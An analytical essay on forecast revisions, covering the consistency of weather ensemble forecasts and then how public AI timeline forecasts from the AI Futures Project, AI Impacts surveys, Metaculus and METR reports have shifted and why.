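NCEP's upgrade in September 2020 supports this. It introduced a new model, increased the number of altered members from 20 to 30 and improved the spread, which had been too small. Before the upgrade, NCEP's mean divergence was significantly larger than the other centres'. Afterwards, there was no significant difference. All three centres' forecasts became less jumpy in the second period, probably partly because of the storms themselves, but comparing the centres over the same storms allows for that.

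Jumpiness can even go with skill. Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2025), in *Skill and consistency of ECMWF forecasts of Atlantic tropical cyclone genesis*, studied forecasts of whether a tropical storm would form. In half of the observed cases, the ensemble gave a first indication at least seven days ahead, but strong signals often appeared less than three days ahead. The forecasts jumped most in the central and eastern Atlantic, where they were also more skilful, and in cases where the first signal came early. A probability that rises above zero a week ahead has many chances to go up and down. If an ensemble gives no sign of a storm until the day before, its earlier forecasts agree with one another but give no warning.

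### When a jump exposes a faulty ensemble

Some jumps do show that the earlier forecast was flawed. In Richardson's example, Monday's ensemble predicts landfall somewhere on the Texas coast. If Tuesday's ensemble points to one part of that coast, the two forecasts are consistent, because new observations have ruled out some of Monday's possibilities. But if it points to Florida, where none of Monday's members went, the forecasts are inconsistent, and Monday's ensemble should have included Florida among the risks.

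Even then, a single jump doesn't prove that the ensemble is faulty. Suppose Monday's information justified a 2 per cent chance of landfall in Florida. A perfect ensemble with 50 members would still contain no Florida landfall about 36 per cent of the time, since $0.98^{50}$ is 0.36. Identifying a fault takes repeated cases. If both ensembles are sound, a member picked at random from Tuesday's should fall outside the range of Monday's 50 members in about one case in 25. If that happens in one case in five, Monday's range is too narrow. This is a simple form of the test that Wilkinson and Ferro apply to entire distributions.

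The same reasoning limits how much forecasts should normally jump. In a sound forecasting system, the average divergence from one forecast to the next should equal the average improvement in accuracy, just as the expected movement of a probability equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Random jumps would add to the divergence without improving the forecast. Richardson and colleagues found that divergence and improvement were about equal at each centre, with close agreement for ECMWF at every distance. On average, ECMWF's hurricane forecasts moved about as much as they should have, although a few cases like Laura were extreme.

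### A risk that keeps coming back

The best evidence that successive runs can be useful comes from forecasts of heavy rain in France. Marchal, Bouttier and Nuissier (2025), in *Is considering (in)consistency between runs so useless for weather forecasting?*, studied a 17-member ensemble that runs four times a day. They examined the chance that the next day's rainfall would exceed various amounts anywhere within 25 km of a weather station, in 164 such areas over about a year.

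They counted how many of the three earlier runs had at least one member predicting that much rain. On average, the latest run's probabilities were about right. But they tended to be too high when none of the earlier runs had shown the risk, and too low when all three had, especially if the latest probability was 15 per cent or less.

Marchal and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that corrects the latest probability using this count. For rain above 30 mm, the model raised a 20 per cent probability to 30 per cent if all the earlier runs had shown the risk, and cut it almost to zero if none had. These corrections made the probabilities more reliable on days that the team had not used to fit the model.

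An efficient forecast would already include any useful information from earlier runs, so the latest run was leaving some out. The small ensemble may be part of the reason. With 17 members and a true probability of 20 per cent, the standard error from chance alone is about 10 percentage points. A new risk may appear in only one or two members by chance and vanish in the next run. It is harder to attribute a risk to chance when it has appeared in four runs.

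But Marchal and colleagues found similar biases when they pooled the members of all four runs, so the number of members can't fully explain the biases. Members of the same run may also share errors in its starting state. If 12 of 68 pooled members predict heavy rain, the estimated risk is probably more reliable when three come from each run than when all 12 come from one.

This result isn't evidence for d(prog)/dt, because the correction depends on how many earlier runs showed a risk, not on whether the risk was rising or falling. The result also comes from one year and one small ensemble, and a single storm can affect many of the 164 areas on the same day, so the areas aren't independent cases. A large ensemble might need much less correction.

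### Why forecasters move less than their models

Human forecasters often change their published forecasts by less than the models suggest. At the US National Hurricane Center, a forecaster who follows every new model run risks moving a storm's predicted path west in the morning and back east in the evening. Meteorologists call this the windshield-wiper effect. In a survey that Richardson cites, warning coordinators at the US National Weather Service said inconsistency was a key problem that damaged their credibility.

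Users have practical reasons to want steady forecasts. A port that closes, reopens and closes again pays for each change. Richardson also describes work by McLay, who fed series of ensemble forecasts into a simple model of a decision-maker and found that the jumpiest series led to the greatest total expense.

Suppose the latest model run moves a hurricane's predicted landfall 160 km east. The forecaster moves the published forecast 80 km east and plans to add the rest in 12 hours if the next run agrees. If the whole shift reflects new information about the storm, people near the new landfall lose 12 hours of accurate warning. Readers also don't know that the forecaster expects to move the forecast farther east.

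But if half of the variance of such shifts is noise, 80 km is the right amount. The forecaster is then filtering the model, as an economist should do with an unreliable first estimate of growth. The right amount of damping therefore depends on the forecasting system. A new risk that appears in two members of a small rain ensemble deserves caution. The hurricane results give much less reason to damp a shift in the whole ECMWF ensemble, because the average shift matched the average gain in accuracy.

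Combining several centres' forecasts is often a better way to reduce jumpiness. The centres rarely jump together, so their random errors partly cancel. If three centres make independent errors of equal variance, averaging their forecasts cuts that variance by two thirds without delaying new information that all three have used.

Forecasters can also keep a decision steady without distorting the forecast. When the predicted landfall moves from the western to the eastern Gulf coast, they can publish the new position, add a warning in the east and keep the western warning until another run confirms the change. Pappenberger and Cloke (2011), in *HESS Opinions*, discuss the same difficulty in flood forecasting, where successive forecasts can lead to opposite conclusions about whether to issue a warning. They question whether inconsistency is entirely undesirable.

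Forecasters can help users by telling them how much change to expect. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the average position in a five-day hurricane forecast moves about 80 to 90 km sideways when the next forecast arrives 12 hours later. The typical sideways error of ECMWF's five-day forecast was about 175 km. If revisions of about 80 km are efficient and the errors are roughly bell-shaped, waiting 12 hours reduces the expected error to $\sqrt{175^2-80^2}$, or about 156 km. An emergency manager can weigh that modest improvement against losing 12 of the 120 hours for an evacuation.

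### Are machine-learned models steadier?

Machine-learned weather models learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes, instead of solving the equations of physics. The German weather service has run one, AICON, operationally since March 2026. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *AICON*, compared the consistency of this model and ICON, the service's physics-based model, using forecasts of wind speed, humidity, pressure and rain at weather stations in April 2026.

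The comparison used a version of the flip-flop index that adds up every move away from the final value. AICON's forecasts were significantly more consistent than the other model's for all four variables, at every forecast distance, in both the tropics and the northern middle latitudes. Both models start from the same estimate of the atmosphere, so the difference in consistency comes from how each model turns that estimate into a forecast.

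Göcke and colleagues suggest that forecasters and users may find consistent forecasts more trustworthy, but their results also give reason to be careful about that trust. In the summer of 2025 and the following winter, AICON's surface pressure forecasts were less accurate than ICON's beyond about two days, though pressure was one of the variables for which AICON was more consistent in April. AICON's forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground, however, were often better than ICON's in the first few days, especially in summer.

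AICON also produces smoother maps than ICON, and *AIFS ENS becomes operational* describes the same tendency in the first generation of machine-learned models. Training that penalises squared errors encourages a model to leave out small features it can't place accurately. This can improve a forecast of the mean, since the best forecast should vary less than the weather does. But AICON also forecast Typhoon Sinlaku as too weak in April 2026, and a user who needs the maximum wind speed would be worse off.

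Smoothing lowers the flip-flop index even if the model is no better at using new observations. The index is in the units of the forecast, so halving every departure from the average would halve the index. Unlike Zsótér and colleagues, Göcke and colleagues didn't divide by the variability of each model's forecasts, so we can't tell how much of AICON's advantage comes from smoothing.

A model could also be too steady because small differences don't grow in it as they do in the atmosphere. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) examines this growth in newer machine-learned models that produce ensembles. Some purely data-driven models had realistic total energy but didn't transfer it realistically between large and small weather systems. If a model also damps the effect of small differences in its starting state, its successive runs will agree more than they should. Comparing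 how much those runs differ on average with how much accuracy improves on average would help show whether the extra consistency is justified.

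## How have public forecasts of AI timelines been revised, and why?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability. Unlike a daily weather forecast, which can be checked the next day, it has no outcome to compare it with until that level is reached. We therefore have no forecast errors to study yet, only the dates forecasters gave and their reasons for changing them. Many people call this level artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they define it in very different ways, so each date has to be given with its definition.

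### What each date refers to

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, keeps the most detailed record of forecast revisions. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, helped write the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines its two main milestones. An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is what the group now means by AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

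AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the latest results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects odds from Metaculus and from Manifold, a prediction market.

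| Series | What has to happen | Latest forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, automated coder | A company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| AI Futures Project, TED-AI | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Kokotajlo about mid-2029, Lifland about mid-2033 (April 2026) |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 (answers from December 2024) |
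| AI Impacts, full automation | Machines could do every occupation | 2098 (answers from December 2024) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Most panellists agree that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 (April–May 2026) |
| Metaculus and Manifold | "AGI" before 2030 | 49 per cent (June 2026) |

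In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again.

The two AI Impacts rows come from the same survey but are 56 years apart. The dates should be close, because machines that can do every task better than people can presumably do every occupation too. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though the different wordings probably account for part of it.

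The prediction sites show a similar effect. AI Digest lists a 27 per cent chance of AGI before 2028, but a 30 per cent chance that by the end of 2026 AGI will perform any computer-based task within an hour. Metaculus has also asked about general AI under more than one name. Kokotajlo answered its question about "human-machine intelligence parity" in 2018. In 2020, Lifland gave a median of 2041 for "weakly general AI" and probably expected AGI itself to take longer.

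The expert panel's median date of 2050 assumes that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. Combining the two figures gives a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The experts' conditional chance reaches 75 per cent in 2065, or 60 per cent overall, so without the condition the median would fall somewhere in the late 2050s. The gap between 2050 and Kokotajlo's mid-2029 reflects different definitions and different kinds of median, as well as different opinions.

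### Two forecasters from 2018 to 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past median dates for AGI. The table adds the April 2026 revision, which made both about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
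| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 – January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

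The largest changes in Kokotajlo's column are the least reliable. In 2018 he gave a 30 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40 per cent. The group guessed from these answers that his medians were about 2070 and 2050, so a ten-point rise in one probability became a twenty-year change. The date moved another twenty years earlier in November 2020, when he gave a 50 per cent chance that "the point of no return" would come by 2030, which is a different event from human-level AI. In November 2023 he forecast a third milestone, giving 2027 as the year by which AI could automate 99 per cent of fully remote jobs.

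Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 by July 2022, after badly underestimating progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. By December 2024 his forecast was 2032. He attributes this change partly to faster progress than he had expected, probably including GPT-4. Early versions of the group's timelines model also gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI systems scored higher than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved from 2038 to 2035, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. They may have given him good arguments, or he may simply have conformed to their views.

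Many other forecasters shortened their timelines in 2023 and 2024. Kokotajlo didn't, because he had already moved his forecast to 2027 in December 2022, after joining OpenAI, and he kept that forecast for two years. The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu didn't shorten his timeline either.

In 2025 the usual direction reversed. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved later, while Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, moved earlier. Kokotajlo went from 2027 to 2028 in February, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. The argument estimates when AI will do well on research benchmarks, then adds time for the gap between benchmarks and real work. In April Lifland moved his own forecast earlier, from 2032 to 2031, because the model he had built on this work gave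 earlier dates than his. The two forecasts moved closer together, but the revisions are not independent evidence because both drew on the same work.

Lifland then pushed his forecast back by two years in July 2025, after the team corrected its model and evidence appeared that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. In November he pushed it back another two years, based on early results from a new model. So a good part of his change in 2025 came from rebuilding the model.

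Well-known forecasters who published new dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. We should expect some selection, since people whose views haven't changed have less reason to publish. Even after the April revision, Kokotajlo's date was about a year later than when *AI 2027* came out, and Lifland's was about two years later.

One exchange shows how noisy these forecasts can be. In the forum discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, placed his median for an automated coder closer to Kokotajlo's and his median for TED-AI closer to Lifland's. He then examined his numbers more carefully, moved slightly later, and decided that he was close to Lifland on both. He cited no new event as a reason for the change, and remarked that his views weren't very stable on reflection. Another of his revisions had a clearer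 cause. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that he came to expect much stronger performance within the year on large programming tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check.

### Taking the April 2026 revision apart

In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought his median forecast for an automated coder forward by about 18 months, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasting model behind this date relied on the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Futures Project used the horizon at 80 per cent success, and each author estimated how quickly it doubles and what length it must reach before an AI counts as an automated coder.

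The AI Futures Project gives four reasons for the change:

- METR had released version 1.1 of the measure, with a new set of tasks.
- METR had results for new models: Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo cut the horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

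We can't add these up as four separate effects, because the new tasks and new models partly explain the shorter doubling time. The new models' results are new facts. The switch to version 1.1 is a change of method, like moving to a different price index, and it made even the past trend look faster. The forecasters also mention further analysis of data points they already had, which is old information used late. They don't say how much each contributed to the cut in the doubling time.

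The cut from three years to one is harder to classify. Opus 4.6 was new, but the requirement describes how difficult a software engineer's job is, which didn't change when the model came out. Kokotajlo had changed his mind about what an AI would need in order to do that job.

*We need Git for AI Timelines*, a forum post that calls for forecasters to record each change separately, puts the effect of this cut at around half of the 18 months. *We need Git for AI Timelines* contains no calculation to support the figure. No published run of the model changes the requirement from three years to one and leaves everything else alone, but Lifland reported two runs in reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project, and they allow a rough check:

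| Doubling time | Required horizon | Automated coder arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 1 year | June 2028 |
| 4.5 months | 1 year | October 2028 |
| 4.5 months | 125 years | December 2029 |

When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours from there takes about 10.4 doublings. In the October 2028 run, they take 30 months, or 2.9 months each. Going from one year to 125 years takes $\log_2 125$, or about seven, more doublings. In the model, these take 14 months, or two months each. The later doublings are faster because progress accelerates in the model.

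Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes the $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, doublings between them. If each doubling takes 2.0 to 2.9 months, the date moves three to five months earlier. With the old, slower doubling time, it might have moved six.

The 1.6 doublings would account for nine months, half of the total, only if each took the full 5.5 months that Kokotajlo had previously estimated for the present. But if doublings never sped up, going from 1.5 hours to three years would take about 66 months, and the automated coder would arrive in late 2031. He had forecast late 2029, which implies that he expected doublings to speed up.

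The doubling time seems to have mattered more than the requirement. Lifland's first two runs differ by half a month in doubling time and four months in the date. If each half month has about the same effect, the cut from 5.5 months to 4 accounts for about a year of the shift, leaving around six months for the requirement and everything else. Lifland's own forecast also suggests this. His median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, at least as far as Kokotajlo's, with a smaller cut in the doubling time and no announced cut in the requirement.

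So the requirement probably accounts for between a sixth and a third of Kokotajlo's shift. This range is rough because the runs use the median value of every input, and because in the model the requirement also affects how soon AI begins to speed up AI research.

The post's point about timing is stronger. Five days after the update, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and METR later measured its 80 per cent horizon at three hours and six minutes, about twice the April figure. Kokotajlo's team replied that it bundles small changes into quarterly updates. It said it could publish them as they occur but worried about the extra effort. This effort corresponds to the fixed cost of revising in Baley and Turén's model of inflation forecasters.

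### How much depends on METR's measure?

The April date depended heavily on an assumption that nobody can yet check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. One of them sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use the time horizon in this way.

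The AI Futures Project accepted much of this criticism. In its August 2026 update, the group called the method's weaknesses huge, because it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group therefore added two other ways to estimate the date.

The first is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the point where an automated coder exists. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

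$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. The other method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that fit their existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift estimates.

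The August update also changed the event being forecast. The forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. The group's earlier documents had implied that its dates allowed for such delays, though some members had assumed there would be none. A forecaster who had allowed for delays would give an earlier date after removing them, even without new evidence. The total change in August was small, so the new assumption could account for a large part of it.

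A similar problem affects the group's comparison of events with *AI 2027*. In April the group judged that events were moving about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and in August it said 70 to 90 per cent. But in between, it dropped some older predictions and began to grade public and internal uplift separately. These changes may explain part of the apparent speed-up.

### How press reports mixed up the dates

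When the AI Futures Project published its new model around the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his prediction. His median forecast for AGI had moved later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030, but the group complained that the Guardian, the Independent and other outlets had compared different kinds of numbers.

They took 2027 as the starting point. That was the year the forecasters had considered most likely (the mode), which can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that a milestone will arrive in 2027, 15 per cent for 2028, 12 per cent for 2029, 10 per cent for 2030 and smaller chances for later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative chance first passes 50 per cent. If a newspaper reports the mode one year and the median the next, the forecast will appear to have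 slipped by three years even though it hasn't changed.

Some reports then compared the old mode with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. That date isn't the model's median forecast either. For example, if a project has two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or six years, setting both to their median gives a total of four years. But the median total across the nine equally likely combinations is seven years.

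The project's website also caused confusion, because it showed results based on Lifland's inputs by default, and several reports presented these as Kokotajlo's view. Measured from 2027, the apparent delay is about three and a half years using Kokotajlo's median of December 2030, but about seven and a half using Lifland's median of January 2035. The like-for-like change in Kokotajlo's median was about two and a half years.

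The group shares some of the blame. It admits that it hadn't published its old medians or its new mode prominently, and it put a year in its scenario's title. That year was slightly out of date by publication. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. His median was 2027 when they started the first draft in January 2024, and 2028 by the time they published.

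### Did the researchers in the surveys change their minds?

Every revision in the AI Impacts series has moved in the same direction. The table shows when researchers answered, the median date for each of the two questions, and how far away the median HLMI date was at the time.

| Answers collected | HLMI | Years away | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| June–August 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
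| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Changes in wording can't explain much of this. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the 12-year drop between 2022 and 2023 reflects different answers to the same question. However, Zhang and colleagues changed many of the questions in a 2019 follow-up survey, including the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that much of the data isn't directly comparable. Adding 2019 to this table would therefore make the comparison less reliable.

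The pool of respondents changed between surveys. In 2016 and 2022 the survey went to people who had recently published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. By the 2024 survey the list had grown to six conferences and journals, and the number of respondents rose from 738 in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023. Researchers who publish at the added venues may have different expectations, which could have moved the median. Comparing only respondents from the original two conferences would remove this effect.

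Changes in who publishes also affect who is surveyed. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and used 1,580 of them. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey samples from. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the survey has been losing some of the people who forecast the earliest dates, and the real shift in opinion may be larger than the table shows.

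I still think most of the drop after 2022 reflects a change of opinion. The forecast date for automating every occupation also moved earlier, and many individual forecasters moved their own dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, which a change in the sample can't explain.

Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026, 21 months later. Over roughly the same period, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2027 to December 2030 and then back to about mid-2029. The survey can't show whether other researchers made similar revisions, because they answered it before his forecast changed. A chart that plotted the surveys by publication date would show researchers bringing their forecasts forward by five years in 2026, although they did so between October 2023 and December 2024.

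The 2023 survey has already been reported as if it were new. Its preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), appeared in January 2024, about three months after the researchers answered. When a journal later published the study, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reported that the survey had come out that month. Readers who had followed Kokotajlo's and Lifland's later dates in the meantime could easily have taken the 2047 figure for a new opinion.

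The Forecasting Research Institute avoids several of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly and matching each person's answers across surveys, as Engelberg and colleagues recommended for economic forecasts. It published results from its April–May 2026 survey in June. But it has no earlier answers to compare with its median AGI dates of 2050 and 2047, so those dates don't yet show how forecasts have been revised.

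It did repeat a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered in the summer of 2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individually, 74 per cent stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15 per cent raised it by more than a point and 11 per cent lowered it by more than a point.

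The panel's questions also need careful reading, because some ask forecasters to predict what the panel itself will conclude. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its first report after critics objected to its description of one of these questions. Another, the AGI question, asks when more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, so a forecaster who expects AGI in 2040 and ten years of argument about whether it has arrived should answer 2050.

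## What do revisions to AI timelines say about the pace of AI progress?

A revised timeline shows how AI progress compared with what the forecaster expected, which can be very different from how fast AI is progressing. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reported that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically, so progress by that measure was roughly 50 per cent faster than usual. But he had seen good arguments for a much bigger jump, to a horizon of perhaps eight hours by August. Because that jump didn't happen, the case for very short timelines weakened even though progress had sped up.

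Most of the tests in earlier sections need a known outcome or many revisions, and AI timelines have neither. The error-on-revision regression needs an outcome. Testing whether revisions are correlated with one another doesn't, but Kokotajlo's dates for AGI contain only about 11 revisions since 2018. A correlation estimated from so few has a standard error of about 0.3, so a slow forecaster with a true correlation of 0.46 would usually pass the test. Augenblick and Rabin's test of excess movement also works without an outcome, but they advise against using it until the total movement reaches 3. A change from 50 to 80 per cent adds 0.09, so reaching 3 would take about 33 changes of that size.

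Pooling forecasters doesn't help much, because they are all forecasting the same event in the same history, so a run of surprises would move all their dates in the same direction.

### A median that moved sixteen months

The best series for working out the effect of waiting comes from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question that the user Anthony posted in January 2020. The table shows the community's forecast on six dates. The first row comes from a copy with an older title, *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*.

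| Date of copy | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | September 2025 | 11 December 2026 | October 2029 |
| 18 July 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 9 May 2030 |
| 31 August 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 19 April 2027 | 5 June 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | – | 17 October 2027 | – |
| 26 July 2026 | – | 23 August 2028 | – |
| 26 October 2026 | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |

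Between 31 August 2025 and 26 July 2026, a period of just under 11 months, the median moved 16 months later. If the event had the same chance of happening every day, the median would have moved about 11 months later simply because the event had not yet happened. The other five months or so need another explanation.

But the forecasters didn't believe in a constant chance. With a median 20 months away, a constant chance would put the lower quartile 8 months away and the upper quartile 39 months away. The published quartiles were 4 and 57 months away. We can use them to work out how far the median should have moved if forecasters had learned only that the event hadn't happened yet:

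1. By 26 July 2026, 198 of the 465 days between the lower quartile and the median had passed. Spreading that quarter of the probability evenly, about 35.6 per cent of the original probability lay on dates that had gone.
2. Half of the remaining 64.4 per cent is 32.2 per cent, so the new median is the date by which the original forecast had reached 67.8 per cent.
3. That date is 815 days into the 1,143 days between the old median and the upper quartile, or 12 July 2029.

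Other reasonable ways of spreading the probability give dates from May 2029 onwards. On this calculation, the passage of time alone should have moved the median 25 to 27 months later. It moved by only 16, so the forecasters' new median was nine to eleven months earlier than their own distribution implied. The revision could therefore reflect mild optimism about AI progress, even though it looks like pessimism.

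The calculation assumes that a year without an announcement rules out the dates in that year, which may not be true for this question. The question resolves to the day on which the public first learned of a system that was later judged to qualify, and that day can be in the past. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts vote. In the October 2026 copy, Metaculus shows a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September, a month before the copy was made. Some forecasters may think that an existing system already qualifies, and others may not have updated their forecasts. If all the probability on past dates came from forecasters who think a system already qualifies, a year without an announcement would rule out no dates and the median wouldn't have to move. The expected drift could therefore be anything from zero to 27 months, a range that includes the actual drift of 16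 months.

Unusually, the question also requires a single unified system, not a collection of specialised ones, and that system has to master *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game. A trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a betting market on the same question, bet against it for these two reasons. AI could become far better at programming or research without anyone testing one system on every requirement.

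Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus's other main question, about the first "general" AI system, moved about eight months earlier, from June 2033 to October 2032. The median for weakly general AI moved ten months later. If forecasters had come to believe that AI progress was slowing, both dates should have moved later. The passage of time and the wording of the question about weakly general AI explain the difference better.

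Changes in who forecasts probably explain less. The number of forecasters rose from 1,674 to about 1,800. If every newcomer had given a very late date and all predictions counted equally, the median would have moved from the 50th to about the 54th percentile of the original group's predictions. But Metaculus gives recent predictions more weight, and its count of forecasters includes people who answered years ago and never returned, so the active group could have changed much more.

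By October 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI had moved earlier again, by nearly a year, and the date for general AI had reached November 2030. Anyone who had taken the July figure as a sign of a slowdown would have had to withdraw the claim.

Two older medians, 18 October 2025 and January 2026, have already passed with the question still open. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* described the January 2026 median as about 25 years earlier than the forecast of early 2020. A median has an even chance of passing before the event happens, and both medians concern the same event, so the passing of both is roughly as surprising as a single outcome with a 50% probability.

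### Many forecasters, one report

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their forecast dates much earlier within about two weeks. Most were responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Judging by scores on well-specified tests, they estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

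Five days after the report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The forecasts focus on a superhuman AI researcher, a milestone reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this an even chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the authors expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also shortened his timelines considerably, because the report suggests that AI is improving faster and speeding up research more than he had realised.

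These forecasters agree partly because they read the same document. Lifland and colleagues call it their biggest single source of evidence. If the errors in $n$ forecasters' revisions have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the revisions contain as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten revisions with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Mother Jones also describes the people who worry about AI takeover as a small world, so they probably share other sources and arguments too.

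The same problem affects the methods within the AI Futures Project's update. One method extrapolates how much more productive AI developers say they are, and gives mid-2028. Another extrapolates Anthropic's own classification of how much of its research AI has automated, and gives late 2027. A third keeps the group's old model but discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate, and gives February 2027. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their progress, or METR misread the company's data, several of these methods will be wrong in the same direction.

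Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

A forecaster should therefore treat METR's figure like a noisy first estimate of economic growth. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times. If a forecaster had expected 1.2 and trusts both numbers equally, her best estimate is now their geometric mean, about 1.4. Keeping only the simulated futures that match 1.7 would treat METR's figure as exact.

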